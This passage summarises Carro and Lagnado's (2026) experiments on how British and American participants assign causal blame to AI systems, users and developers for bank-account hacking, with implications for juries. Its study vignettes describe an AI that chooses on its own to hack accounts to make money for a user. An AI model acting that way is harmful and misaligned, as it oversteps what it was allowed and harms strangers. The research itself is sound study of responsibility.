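American juries often decide these questions, and jurors bring their ordinary sense of what caused what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five online experiments that studied this sense in British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which someone lost money because an AI or a person hacked bank accounts, then rated how far each party caused the loss on a scale from 0 to 100.

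The first experiment had 50 participants, and each of the others had about 160. These are the average causal ratings from the second and third:

| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| A user tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells a person to make money by hacking, and the person does | 84 | 56 |
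| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

When one party chose to hack without being told to, participants rated that party as the greater cause, whether it was the human or the AI. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they rated the human as the greater cause, whether the human gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having little freedom to refuse.

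When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought removing the user or removing the AI would have been about equally likely to prevent the loss, but they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Their ratings therefore do not simply follow the but-for test. Intention and control seem to account for much of that gap, and the law usually considers those separately from cause in fact.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants gave the developer similarly high causal ratings in both versions. Where the AI had chosen to hack on its own, the developer's rating did not differ significantly from the AI's. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

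This suggests jurors may be willing to hold developers responsible for what an AI does on its own. But the participants read short stories that stated everyone's contribution plainly. They did not hear conflicting experts, receive a judge's instructions or discuss the case with anyone. The stories also concerned theft from strangers, so the results may not apply to cases about a user's own death.

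In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but their average causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system. The user's lawyer would therefore have reason to describe the AI to the jury as several components, and the AI company's lawyer to describe it as one.
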